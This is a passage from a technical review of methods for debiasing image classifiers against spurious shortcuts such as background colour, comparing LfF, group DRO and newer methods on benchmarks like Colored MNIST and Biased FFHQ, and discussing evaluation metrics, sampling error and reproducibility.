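| Shortcut only | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0% | 0 |
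| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% | 1 |

Random guessing gets an ideal gap and an ideal ratio, so neither measure is informative without an accuracy beside it. A ratio can also be too high, although Lee and colleagues describe a high ratio as fair. Their LfF results on Waterbirds at a share of 2% (66.1% unbiased, 75.7% conflicting) imply an aligned accuracy of 56.5% and a ratio of about 1.34. That network did much worse on birds in their usual habitat than on birds outside it.

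### What pooling can hide

All of these measures treat the conflicting images as one group. On Colored MNIST, that group combines 90 cells, so a network can fail completely on one of them with little effect on the total. Suppose a test set has 100 images per cell, and a network gets 91 right in each of 89 conflicting cells but misclassifies every blue 7. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, but its conflicting accuracy is 8,099 out of 9,000, or 90.0%. If it classified blue 7s as accurately as the rest, its conflicting accuracy would be 91.0%.

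Something similar happened on Multi-Color MNIST, the dataset with two background colours per digit. Zhao and colleagues proposed a method that estimates which training images are conflicting and then balances how strongly the two kinds influence training. They tested it on four groups:

| Left colour | Right colour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100.0% |
| aligned | conflicting | 89.7% |
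| conflicting | aligned | 96.1% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 24.3% |

The reported average is 77.5%, the best of the five methods compared. But the network classified fewer than a quarter of the digits correctly when both colours were bias-conflicting, and the average gives these images less weight than an unbiased test set would. With ten colours on each side, assigned independently, 81% of images would have two conflicting colours and 1% would have two aligned ones. Weighted that way, the same four accuracies average 37.4%.

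*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy alongside overall accuracy, as does *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) for hair colour, where only 6% of the blond people are men. Worst-group accuracy avoids the pooling problem but depends on few images. Vitry and colleagues count 180 blond men and 9,767 women who aren't blond in the CelebA test set, and they warn against relying on overall accuracy alone when the groups are so unequal. But an accuracy near 50% on 180 images has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points from random sampling of the test images.

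Having many small cells also lowers the worst-group score by chance. If a network's true accuracy were 60% in all 90 conflicting cells of the digit grid, with 100 test images in each, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be around 48%. Worst-group scores from a ten-by-ten grid are therefore not comparable with those from a two-by-two grid.

### How precise is a score?

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different accuracy. For a network with true accuracy p, tested on N images, the standard error is

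$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. At 60% accuracy, it is about ±3 points with the 1,000 bias-conflicting images in the 2022 version of Biased FFHQ, and ±4.3 points with 500, which may be the number in the 2021 version.

Papers usually print a different kind of uncertainty, the standard deviation over several training runs, which measures how much the result depends on the random starting point and the order of the training images. Every run uses the same test images, so this standard deviation doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other test images. The next table compares the two kinds of uncertainty for the conflicting test sets that Lee and colleagues used in 2022. The last column gives their standard deviations over five runs of ordinary training, with conflicting images making up 0.5% of the training set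 (1% for BAR).

| Dataset | Conflicting test images | Standard error at 60% accuracy | Deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 8,963 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Waterbirds | 4,327 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Biased FFHQ | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| BAR | 280 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

On Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, training is the main source of noise, so more runs would help. On Biased FFHQ and BAR, the test set contributes about as much noise as training does, and repeating the training removes only part of the test set's effect.

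Published differences between methods are often smaller than this. On Biased FFHQ, Hong and colleagues report 63.7% for their method and 63.6% for LfF, a difference of about one image in 1,000, and put their own figure in bold as the best result. Lee and colleagues' 2021 method beat LfF by 1.7 points on the same benchmark. On BAR at a share of 1%, the best method in the 2022 comparison beat ordinary training by 1.7 points, a difference of about five photographs.

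Both methods are tested on the same images, so only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison, and the margin for a single score doesn't quite apply to such differences. If exactly one of two networks is right on 200 of 1,000 images, the 95% margin for the difference between their scores is about ±2.8 points. That is still larger than the 1.7-point difference on Biased FFHQ, but readers could calculate the margin properly only if a paper published its predictions for each image.

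Some reported gains are more convincing. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) treats conflicting examples as outliers among a biased network's internal features, and reports an average improvement of about 3% on real photographs and Waterbirds. A gain of that size on Biased FFHQ alone would be borderline, but averaging over several test sets reduces the sampling error.

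Repeating an experiment elsewhere can change a score by more than either kind of uncertainty suggests. Three papers report conflicting accuracy on Biased FFHQ at a share of 0.5% for the same three methods, with standard deviations between runs:

| Method | Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Hong and colleagues, 2024 | Lee and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.9 ± 2.7 | 54.5 ± 0.6 | 48.8 ± 1.4 |
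| LfF | 62.2 ± 1.0 | 63.6 ± 2.9 | 52.5 ± 3.6 |
| Feature augmentation (Lee and colleagues, 2021) | 63.9 ± 0.3 | 59.5 ± 3.8 | 46.8 ± 2.3 |

Feature augmentation is the best of the three in the paper that introduced it, second in the next column and last in the final one, where it does worse than no debiasing. Its score falls by 17 points from the first column to the last, although its standard deviation in the first paper is only 0.3. A standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate, and the true value could be nearly 2 points, but even then a 17-point drop is too large to be chance. The 2022 experiments used a different version of the dataset and chose checkpoints by the Align-Conflict score, so a method's score depends heavily on the details of the experiment as well as on the method.

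## How do results change with the share of bias-conflicting training examples?

A classifier's accuracy on conflicting test images falls as conflicting examples become rarer in its training data, and it falls steeply over the range that most benchmarks use. Nam and colleagues measured this in 2020 by training an ordinary network and LfF three times at each share of conflicting examples, on Colored MNIST and on their two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table gives the average accuracy on conflicting test images, in per cent.

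| Training share | Colored MNIST: ordinary | LfF | Weather and quality: ordinary | LfF | Noise and blur: ordinary | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.2 | 85.8 | 39.4 | 59.6 | 35.0 | 58.6 |
| 2% | 58.1 | 80.7 | 22.7 | 48.7 | 20.5 | 49.0 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 74.2 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 12.1 | 40.8 |
| 0.5% | 28.2 | 63.5 | 10.5 | 28.6 | 10.0 | 32.0 |

On Colored MNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy falls by 13 to 17 points each time the share of bias-conflicting training examples halves. LfF's accuracy falls by only about 4 points per halving when these examples are most common and 11 when they are rarest, so its advantage grows from 10.6 points at a share of 5% to 35.3 points at 0.5%.

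On the corrupted photographs, LfF's advantage over the ordinary network peaks at 26 to 29 points when the share is 1 or 2%, then shrinks to 18 and 22 points at 0.5%. It shrinks because LfF's accuracy keeps falling after the ordinary network's has reached chance. A share of 0.5% leaves about 250 conflicting photographs, or 25 per class, which is probably too few to learn what each class looks like, however heavily LfF weights them.

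Methods that use bias labels show a similar drop in accuracy as conflicting training examples become rarer, even though the labels identify those examples. Group DRO, for example, gives more weight to whichever combination of target and bias attribute has the highest loss. Its accuracy on conflicting digits fell from 83.1% when 5% of training examples were conflicting to 57.1% when 0.5% were.

Even when 5% of training examples are bias-conflicting, accuracy remains well below what networks reach with unbiased data. At that share, LfF reached an unbiased accuracy of 85.4% on the digits and about 59 to 60% on the two sets of photographs. Nam and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on unbiased data, where 90% of examples are bias-conflicting because there are ten classes. These networks reached 96.4% on the digits and about 80% on both sets of photographs.

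### What happens at 20%?

In 2022, Lee and colleagues extended the curve to a bias-conflicting share of 20%. They compared ordinary training with eight debiasing methods on four datasets and averaged five runs. They used the Align-Conflict score to choose settings and checkpoints separately for each dataset and share. On Colored MNIST, their results for ordinary training and LfF are within five points of Nam and colleagues' results at all four shares that both papers tested, so this part of the curve is fairly reproducible.

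The ordinary network's accuracy gap, in points, shrank on every dataset as the share rose:

| Training share | Colored MNIST | Biased FFHQ | Waterbirds | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72.9 | 49.4 | 54.0 | – |
| 1% | 55.8 | 41.6 | 52.7 | 33.1 |
| 2% | 36.8 | 34.3 | 42.8 | – |
| 5% | 20.1 | 18.2 | 34.6 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 7.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 9.1 |

On Waterbirds, doubling the share of bias-conflicting training images from 0.5% to 1% (from 24 to 48 images) made almost no difference. The gap at 20% is also the largest of the four, so a better method could still narrow it considerably.

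But the debiasing methods mostly failed to correct it. The next table compares ordinary training with LfF on conflicting test images.

| Training share | Colored MNIST: ordinary | LfF | Biased FFHQ: ordinary | LfF | Waterbirds: ordinary | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27.0 | 59.1 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 37.2 | 56.0 |
| 1% | 44.1 | 74.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 37.9 | 62.2 |
| 2% | 63.1 | 81.6 | 64.3 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 75.7 |
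| 5% | 79.5 | 85.4 | 80.3 | 69.4 | 55.9 | 67.8 |
| 20% | 92.0 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 81.4 | 69.5 | 72.0 |

On Colored MNIST, ordinary training overtakes LfF as the share of bias-conflicting training examples rises from 5% to 20%. On Biased FFHQ, it is already 11 points ahead at 5%. At 20%, two methods that build on LfF's weighting also scored below ordinary training on both datasets. Feature augmentation, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2021, scored 91.1% on conflicting digits and 89.3% on conflicting faces. BiasEnsemble, which uses several networks to make the biased network more biased, scored 90.4% and 90.5%.

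None of the eight methods beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST when 20% of the training examples were bias-conflicting. On Biased FFHQ, ReBias (Bahng et al.) did best, with 94.4% accuracy, 1.5 points above ordinary training. LfF was ahead by 1.3 points on BAR, but that is about four of the 280 bias-conflicting test photographs.

Lee and colleagues' 2021 results contain an earlier hint of this reversal. On Colored MNIST with 5% bias-conflicting examples, they measured an unbiased accuracy of 80.6% for LfF and 82.2% for ordinary training. The difference is within the noise between runs, but Nam and colleagues had found LfF almost eight points ahead at the same share.

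On both Biased FFHQ and Waterbirds, ordinary training had higher unbiased accuracy than LfF at every share, including those where LfF did much better on conflicting images. The 2022 results also imply aligned accuracies. At a 20% share, LfF's aligned accuracy on Waterbirds was 15 points lower than ordinary training's (73.8% against 89.0%), while its conflicting accuracy was less than 3 points higher. On Biased FFHQ, LfF was about 12 points less accurate at classifying age for both aligned and conflicting faces.

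### Why does reweighting stop helping?

Lee and colleagues found the reversal surprising because LfF and related methods put extra emphasis on the same images on which they then did worse. Part of the explanation is that there is less to gain from reweighting. At a share of 20%, the colour rule misclassifies 9,000 of 45,000 training digits, and those errors dominate the loss even without reweighting.

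This explains why the benefit shrinks, but reweighting must also reduce accuracy for LfF to end up behind. LfF likely identifies conflicting images less reliably. If its biased network also learns the target, that network's loss on conflicting images falls, and the weights no longer separate them from aligned images.

LfF depends heavily on its biased network staying biased. When Nam and colleagues replaced the loss that keeps it biased with ordinary cross-entropy, the network partly learned the digits. With 1% bias-conflicting training examples, LfF's accuracy on conflicting digits dropped from 74.2% to 44.4%, about the same as ordinary training (44.8%). On the two sets of photographs, it fell from about 40% to 17.2% and 14.9%.

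More conflicting training images should have a similar effect, since they make the biased network more likely to learn the target. Lee and colleagues found signs of this on Biased FFHQ even at a low share, apparently 1%. Their biased network, a ResNet-18, classified 74% of conflicting validation faces correctly. When they replaced it with a small three-layer network, this fell to 57%. The debiased network's accuracy on conflicting test faces improved from 60.7% to 66.6%, and its unbiased accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.5%. The validation accuracies are rough, because a 1% share leaves only about 20 conflicting validation faces, but the improvement on the test set is clear.

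A simplified model of training gives a reason to expect this. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a very wide network with two classes and separate parts for the target and the shortcut. Let α be the aligned fraction of the training set, β_c the strength of the target feature and β_s the strength of the shortcut feature. At the start of training, the two parts grow at the rates

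$$R_{\text{target}} = \frac{\beta_c}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{\beta_s(2\alpha - 1)}{2}$$

Every image pushes the network towards the target. Aligned images, which make up a share α of the training set, also push it towards the shortcut, while conflicting images push it away from the shortcut. The net push towards the shortcut is therefore α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. The network learns the shortcut faster than the target if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. Then the loss on conflicting images rises at first while the loss on aligned images falls, and LfF relies on this difference.

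If the shortcut is 1.5 times as strong as the target, then at a conflicting share of 0.5% its effective strength is 1.5 × 0.99, or about 1.49 times that of the target, and the loss on conflicting images rises. At 20%, its effective strength is 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9 times that of the target, and the loss on conflicting images falls from the start. This result covers only the beginning of training in an idealised network, so we can't use it to predict the share at which LfF falls behind on a real dataset. It does show that the early rise in loss on conflicting images, which LfF needs, can disappear while the data are still biased.

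Reweighting can also go wrong by using the wrong amount of emphasis. With bias labels, the right amount is easy to calculate. *Bias In, Bias Out?* uses these weights for a dataset with C classes and C bias values:

$$r_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{1}{C\alpha}, \qquad r_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{C-1}{C(1-\alpha)}$$

Group-balancing weights make every combination of target and bias attribute count equally. With two classes, a bias-conflicting image gets 199 times the weight of a bias-aligned one when conflicting images make up 0.5% of the training set, but only 4 times when they make up 20%. With ten classes, the ratios are 1,791 and 36.

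LfF has no formula for setting weights from the share of bias-conflicting examples, because it isn't given that share. For instance, weights of 0.8 for a conflicting image and 0.02 for an aligned one have a ratio of 40, which would be far too low for a two-class dataset with 0.5% conflicting images and ten times too high for one with 20%. Too high a ratio nearly removes the aligned images from training, and these include most of the examples of what young and old faces look like.

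On Biased FFHQ at a share of 20%, LfF was still about four points more accurate on aligned faces than on conflicting ones. Overcorrection alone should make it more accurate on conflicting images, as it was on Waterbirds at 2%. The Biased FFHQ result fits better with the explanation that LfF's weights no longer correspond to the bias, so it discards useful images more or less arbitrarily.

### Is it the proportion or the number that matters?

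The usual experiments keep the training set about the same size, so lowering the share of bias-conflicting images also lowers their number. Going from 5% to 0.5%, for example, leaves a tenth as many. If the network does worse, it might be because the shortcut is more reliable or because the network has seen too few exceptions to learn from, and these experiments can't show which.

In 2021, Lee and colleagues varied the size of the pool of conflicting images separately from the share of those images in each training batch. They drew the conflicting images from either the 5% or the 1% dataset, which for Colored MNIST means a pool of about 2,450 or 490 images. Each batch of 256 contained either 128 conflicting images (50%) or 2 (about 1%). They trained each combination three times and measured unbiased accuracy.

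| Pool | Conflicting part of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dataset | 50% | 83.8 ± 2.0 | 47.0 ± 0.8 |
| 5% dataset | 1% | 78.0 ± 6.0 | 36.7 ± 0.6 |
| 1% dataset | 50% | 67.2 ± 2.0 | 33.1 ± 0.8 |
| 1% dataset | 1% | 49.9 ± 4.2 | 24.0 ± 0.0 |

A large pool of bias-conflicting images that the network rarely saw gave better results than a small pool that filled half of every batch, by 10.8 points on the digits and 3.6 on the photographs. The difference on the digits is larger but also noisier, since the runs with the large pool varied by six points. Showing conflicting images more often helped with either pool, but showing 64 times as many per batch helped less than making the pool five times as large.

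Lee and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. With 128 conflicting digits per batch from a pool of 490, each one appears about 2,600 times in 10,000 batches. With two per batch from a pool of 2,450, each appears about eight times. A network trained on the same blue 7 thousands of times can memorise that image, which then contributes almost nothing to the loss. The network also can't learn from styles of handwriting that aren't in the pool. If none of the off-colour 7s is tilted or scribbled, for example, it may keep relying on colour for tilted or scribbled 7s.

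In the same paper, ordinary training on Colored MNIST reached an unbiased accuracy of 82.2% with a 5% share of conflicting examples and 52.1% with a 1% share. Training with the large pool and 1% of each batch conflicting, the same proportion as in the 1% dataset, reached 78.0%, about four points below ordinary training on the 5% dataset. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, this setup reached 36.7%, compared with 39.4% for ordinary training at 5%. In this range, most of the fall in accuracy therefore seems to come from having fewer different conflicting images, and rather little from their lower proportion.

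This agrees with Fazla and Hashemi's model, in which the shortcut's advantage depends on 2α − 1. That factor is 0.90 when 5% of training examples are bias-conflicting and 0.98 when 1% are, a small change compared with a 30-point drop in accuracy. At 20% it is 0.60, so the share may matter more when bias-conflicting examples are more common.

Fazla and Hashemi's method trains an ordinary network on a selected tenth of the training set. To choose the images, it first trains one network that favours whatever is easy to learn, then a second to learn what the first can't. Images with a persistently high loss on the first network are probably bias-conflicting, and the method keeps as many of these as fit in the tenth. It fills any remaining places with bias-aligned images, using the second network's losses to estimate how difficult their target features are.

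The test used a version of Colored MNIST in which 0.5% of training examples were bias-conflicting. This version is probably easier than the usual one, since ordinary training with balanced classes averaged 76.0% accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on different subsets.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole training set | 56.6 ± 3.4 |
| Random tenth | 1.8 ± 3.0 |
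| Random tenth, balanced using group labels | 71.7 ± 13.8 |
| Tenth selected by their method | 83.4 ± 1.3 |

A random tenth of the training set has the same share of conflicting images as the whole set but only a tenth as many of them, and worst-group accuracy falls sharply. The selected tenth can keep nearly all the conflicting images while dropping most of the aligned ones, which would raise the conflicting share to about 5%. The share therefore matters when the number of conflicting images is roughly constant, although the method also selects which aligned images to keep, and that may account for some of the gain.

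Another option is to create variety by recombining features. The feature augmentation of Lee and colleagues encodes the target and bias attributes of each image separately, then combines the target features of one image with the bias features of another. For example, it can combine the shape of a red 0 with the colour of an orange 1 to produce the features of an orange 0. On Colored MNIST at a share of 1%, separating the features and reweighting the images gave an unbiased accuracy of 74.0%. Adding the recombined features after 10,000 training steps raised it to 81.7%. Adding them from the start, before the network had separated shape from colour, lowered it to 72.3%.

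The same percentage of bias-conflicting examples can be a harder test on a small dataset such as Waterbirds than on a large one, because the small dataset contains fewer of them.

### Scores since 2024

Newer methods are more accurate across the range of shares, especially at the low end, but their accuracy still falls as the share of bias-conflicting examples shrinks. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) trains a deep and a shallow network together, then trains a third network that learns from both. The deep network tends to learn the shortcut and the shallow one the target. On Colored MNIST, DeNetDM's unbiased accuracy was 93.5% when 5% of training examples were bias-conflicting, 89.3% at 2%, 85.2% at 1% and 74.7% at 0.5%. In 2020, LfF had scored 85.4% at 5% and 63.4% at 0.5%. DeNetDM's scores are averages over five runs. The method trains without bias labels,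 but its settings were tuned on a small unbiased validation set that has them.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* switches off some of an ordinary network's filters or neurons and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. It uses bias labels to choose which to remove, and can then fine-tune the rest. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the researchers started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, used no validation set and reported accuracy at the last step, averaged over three runs. Both recent papers compare their results with the 2021 figures for the mixed version of the dataset, so the table includes those. All the numbers are unbiased accuracies.

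| Method | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Lee and colleagues, 2021) | 23.1 | 25.8 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| LfF (same paper) | 28.6 | 33.1 | 39.9 | 50.3 |
| Feature augmentation (same paper) | 30.0 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
| Deep and shallow networks (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues) | 38.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary training, pre-trained (*Bias In, Bias Out?*) | 22.0 | 26.9 | 33.4 | 47.2 |
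| Subnetwork (same paper) | 21.9 | 23.1 | 42.8 | 55.4 |
| Subnetwork, fine-tuned (same paper) | 34.2 | 42.4 | 50.5 | 57.2 |

The subnetworks alone beat ordinary training by eight or nine points at shares of 2% and 5%, but not at 1% or 0.5%. At 1%, their accuracy also varied by 11 points between runs. Removing filters can only uncover what the original network has already learned about the objects, which may be very little when so few photographs conflict with the bias.

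None of these methods is close to removing the shortcut's effect on the photographs. In a separate test with 1% bias-conflicting training examples, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues measured 69.5% accuracy on aligned images and 39.5% on conflicting ones, a gap of 30 points.

On Biased FFHQ, the best recent scores are about 75% on conflicting faces. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model on the biased data and use it to generate 1,000 images per class, nearly all aligned. They train the biased network only on these images, so it can't memorise the real conflicting ones. They then use this network either to label real images as probably conflicting before training with group DRO, or to supply the weights in an LfF-style method.

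At a share of 0.5%, with three runs and no validation set, the group DRO version scored 74.7% on conflicting faces and the LfF-style version 70.9%. Their unbiased accuracies, averaged over all test faces, were 81.3% and 83.2%, which imply about 88% and 95% on aligned faces. The group DRO version therefore ranks higher on conflicting accuracy but lower on unbiased accuracy.

The group DRO version scored 74.7% when it labeled only misclassified images with an unusually high loss as conflicting, and 71.4% when it labeled every misclassified image that way. On Waterbirds, where the share of conflicting images was 5%, the same choice changed worst-group accuracy by only half a point. Mistaken labels probably do more harm when few of the labeled images are genuinely conflicting. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the method scored 84.2% and ordinary training 83.3%, so reweighting doesn't have to reduce accuracy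 when there is little bias to correct.

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues reported 75.7% accuracy on Biased FFHQ, but their paper gives the share of bias-conflicting training examples as 0.5% in the text and 1% in the results table. Ciranni and colleagues list the 75.7% as an average over all test faces and their own 74.7% as the best conflicting accuracy, but the earlier paper describes a test set of conflicting faces only. If so, both scores measure conflicting accuracy, and the earlier method is one point ahead. Even then, the order of the two is uncertain, because with 500 conflicting faces in the test set, each score has a margin of error of nearly four points.

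BiasedMNIST, which shows digits on coloured backgrounds, has become too easy for methods that use bias labels at the usual shares of bias-conflicting examples. At a 1% share, the fine-tuned subnetworks in *Bias In, Bias Out?* reach an unbiased accuracy of 98.1%. At 0.3%, they reach 95.9%, compared with 66.1% for ordinary training. Without fine-tuning, the subnetworks reach 90.8% at 0.3% if the researchers choose one using an unbiased validation set, and 88.3% if they take the last one.

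*Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) therefore tests much lower shares. Its method, which also uses bias labels, scores 98.9% at a share of 10%, 98.1% at 1%, 92.2% at 0.05%, 90.4% at 0.03% and 44.7% at 0.01%. In a training set of 60,000 digits, the last three shares are about 30, 18 and 6 conflicting images. At 10%, the six comparison methods score between 94.0% and 99.1%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. At 0.05%, they range from 10.1% to 85.4%.

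The 90.4% accuracy from about 18 conflicting images seems hard to reconcile with the importance of variety. One possible explanation is that bias labels let a method learn which features represent colour, and then learn digit shapes from the thousands of aligned images. Reweighting can't do this, because it only changes how much each image counts.

Adding more biases makes the digits difficult again at ordinary shares of bias-conflicting examples. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) tests its method on digits with several planted biases and reports unbiased accuracies of 96.1% at a share of 10%, 91.5% at 5% and 74.6% at 1%. If two biases are independent and each has a conflicting share of 1%, one training image in 10,000 conflicts with both.

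## What else besides the share decides how large the accuracy gap is?

The accuracy gap also depends on the network and on how easy the shortcut is to learn compared with the target. Nam and colleagues tested the second factor in 2020 by swapping the target and bias attributes. An ordinary network had to name the digit in one task, where colour correlated with the label, and the colour in the other, where the digit correlated with the label. In both tasks, the bias-conflicting share was 1% and a red 7 was bias-conflicting. They made the same swap with objects and corruptions in their two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, and trained networks on unbiased data for comparison. The table gives unbiased accuracy, in per cent.

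| Dataset | Target | Bias | Biased training set | Unbiased training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34 | 96.41 |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| Weather and quality | object | corruption | 22.72 | 80.00 |
| Weather and quality | corruption | object | 98.34 | 99.62 |
| Noise and blur | object | corruption | 21.07 | 79.65 |
| Noise and blur | corruption | object | 98.64 | 99.80 |

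The accuracy gap was 55 points when the target was the digit, but it can't have been more than a tenth of a point when the target was colour. On the weather-and-quality photographs, the gap was 85 points when the target was the object and less than 2 points when it was the corruption.

Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased dataset gives lower accuracy on unbiased test data than training on an unbiased dataset, and benign otherwise. Colour is a malignant bias for digit recognition, while the digit is a benign bias for colour recognition. The distinction is one of degree. Networks trained to identify the corruption lost 1.2 or 1.3 points of accuracy, several times the standard deviation between runs, so those biases would also be malignant under a strict reading of the definition.

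Their explanation is that a bias is malignant when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target. This is circular unless ease can be measured some other way. In *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) call for a theoretical definition of "ease of learning", and a Bayes-factor measure of task difficulty is one candidate. The accuracy of the networks trained on unbiased data is a rough guide. They scored higher on colours than on digits, and much higher on corruptions than on objects. In all three datasets, the attribute with the higher score was the one that was malignant as a bias.

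### What the loss curves look like

LfF relies on an early rise in the loss on conflicting images, which appears under a malignant bias. Nam and colleagues found that the loss curves for aligned and conflicting images almost coincide under a benign bias.

The loss on conflicting images rises at first because the network learns to predict the digit from its colour. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is 2.3 on every image. Suppose it then learns the colours and gives every red digit a 99% probability of being a 0. The probability it gives a red 7 of being a 7 falls to about 0.001, and the loss on that image rises to 6.8. Once the aligned images contribute almost nothing to the total loss, the conflicting ones dominate training and their loss falls. Nam and colleagues compare this to a 2017 finding by Arpit and others that networks learn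 common patterns first and fit randomly labelled images later. The cases are similar because a red 7 is much like a mislabelled 0 for a network that classifies by colour.

Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 model of early training helps explain why the swap reverses the result. In the model, a network learns the shortcut first only if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and target features. At a bias-conflicting share of 1%, the shortcut feature needs to be only about 1.02 times as strong as the target feature. Swapping the attributes exchanges the two strengths, and because 2α − 1 is less than 1, the condition can hold for at most one of the two tasks. The model is idealised, but it agrees with all three swaps.

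### Making the shortcut easier to learn

Nam and colleagues also changed the shortcut itself while keeping the bias-conflicting share at 1%. On the digits, they reduced σ, the random variation in each colour, from 0.05 to 0.005. On the photographs, they made the corruptions more severe. They call the four settings levels of "difficulty", which is confusing because the shortcut should be easiest to learn at level 4. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent.

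| Level | Colored MNIST: ordinary | LfF | Weather and quality: ordinary | LfF | Noise and blur: ordinary | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 75.9 | 35.4 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.9 |
| 2 | 50.9 | 74.1 | 29.3 | 47.2 | 27.6 | 43.6 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 72.5 | 26.4 | 44.1 | 22.1 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 50.3 | 74.0 | 22.7 | 41.4 | 20.7 | 41.3 |

Colour noise made almost no difference, probably because there was too little of it to blur the colours. If each colour channel runs from 0 to 1, two random colours are about 0.66 apart on average, which is 13 times the largest σ. The colours were easy to tell apart at every noise level, so the experiment doesn't test a colour shortcut that is hard to read.

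More severe corruption lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 11 to 13 points. But it is easier to notice and makes the object harder to recognise, so the shortcut may not account for the whole drop. The accuracy of Group DRO, which uses bias labels, fell by 17.5 points on the weather-and-quality photographs. Training on unbiased data at each severity level would help separate the two effects, but the 80% in the first table seems to apply only to level 4.

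Like LfF's accuracies on the digits, the ordinary network's two reported accuracies on the weather-and-quality photographs at level 1 can't both be right. A bias-conflicting accuracy of 44.2% would imply an unbiased accuracy of at least 39.8%, but the reported unbiased accuracy is 35.4%.

### Which cue does a network follow?

In the Colored MNIST training set, a digit's shape always matches its label, while its colour matches 99% of the time. The ordinary network still relied heavily on colour, so a network can favour a cue that is easier to learn over one that is slightly more reliable. When two cues are about equally easy to learn, their reliability can determine which one the network favours.

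Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, created Multi-Color MNIST and set the bias-conflicting share to 1% for the left background colour and 5% for the right. An ordinary network had these accuracies:

| Left colour | Right colour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100.0% |
| aligned | conflicting | 97.1% |
| conflicting | aligned | 27.5% |
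| conflicting | conflicting | 5.2% |

When the two colours pointed to different digits, the network mostly followed the left one. Averaging the groups gives an accuracy gap of 82 points for the left colour and 13 for the right. In the 2020 experiments with a single colour, a 5% share produced a gap of about 25 points. The comparison is loose because the two datasets use colour differently, but it suggests a stronger shortcut can partly hide a weaker one.

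LfF stopped the network from following the left colour, but the network switched to the right colour, the weaker shortcut, instead of the digit's shape. LfF scored 98.6% when only the right colour was aligned and 4.7% when only the left one was.

Another possible measure of ease is decodability, or how accurately a single linear layer can read an attribute from a network's last hidden layer. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), cited by Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues, found that an attribute's decodability before training strongly affects whether training emphasises or suppresses it. Decodability depends on the network as well as the images, so the same shortcut could be easier for one network than for another.

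### Does a deeper network rely more on the shortcut?

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues measured how easily the digit and its colour could be decoded from fully connected networks with three, four and five layers, using images of coloured digits. Before training, both attributes were harder to decode from deeper networks, and decodability fell faster with depth for the digit than for the colour. They tracked the three-layer and five-layer networks during training. Early on, colour quickly became more decodable in both, but the digit was more decodable in the three-layer network.

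They also offer a theory. Each attribute has a rank r, roughly the number of dimensions needed to represent it, and they assume that colour has a lower rank than digit shape. The probability that attribute i survives to depth d has the bound

$$\pi_i(d) = \mathcal{O}\left(\rho_d \, r_i^{-d}\right)$$

where ρ_d is roughly the number of dimensions that the network actually uses at that depth. If shape had twice the rank of colour, its bound would be an eighth of colour's at depth 3 and a thirty-second at depth 5. Put more simply, a layer with plenty of room can hold both attributes, while a deeper layer with less room keeps only the simpler one.

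The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The theorem assumes that both attributes predict the label equally well, which is only approximately true of a biased dataset. Its proof also has a gap, because one step replaces (1 + 1/r)^d with r^(−d), although the first is always greater than 1 and the second approaches zero as r grows.

In its first stage, DeNetDM trains a deep and a shallow branch together, adding up their features and passing the sum to a shared classifier. The table gives each branch's accuracy at a bias-conflicting share of 1%.

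| Dataset | Branch | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | five layers | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| Colored MNIST | three layers | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 99.3% | 3.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | three-layer convolutional | 76.7% | 38.5% |

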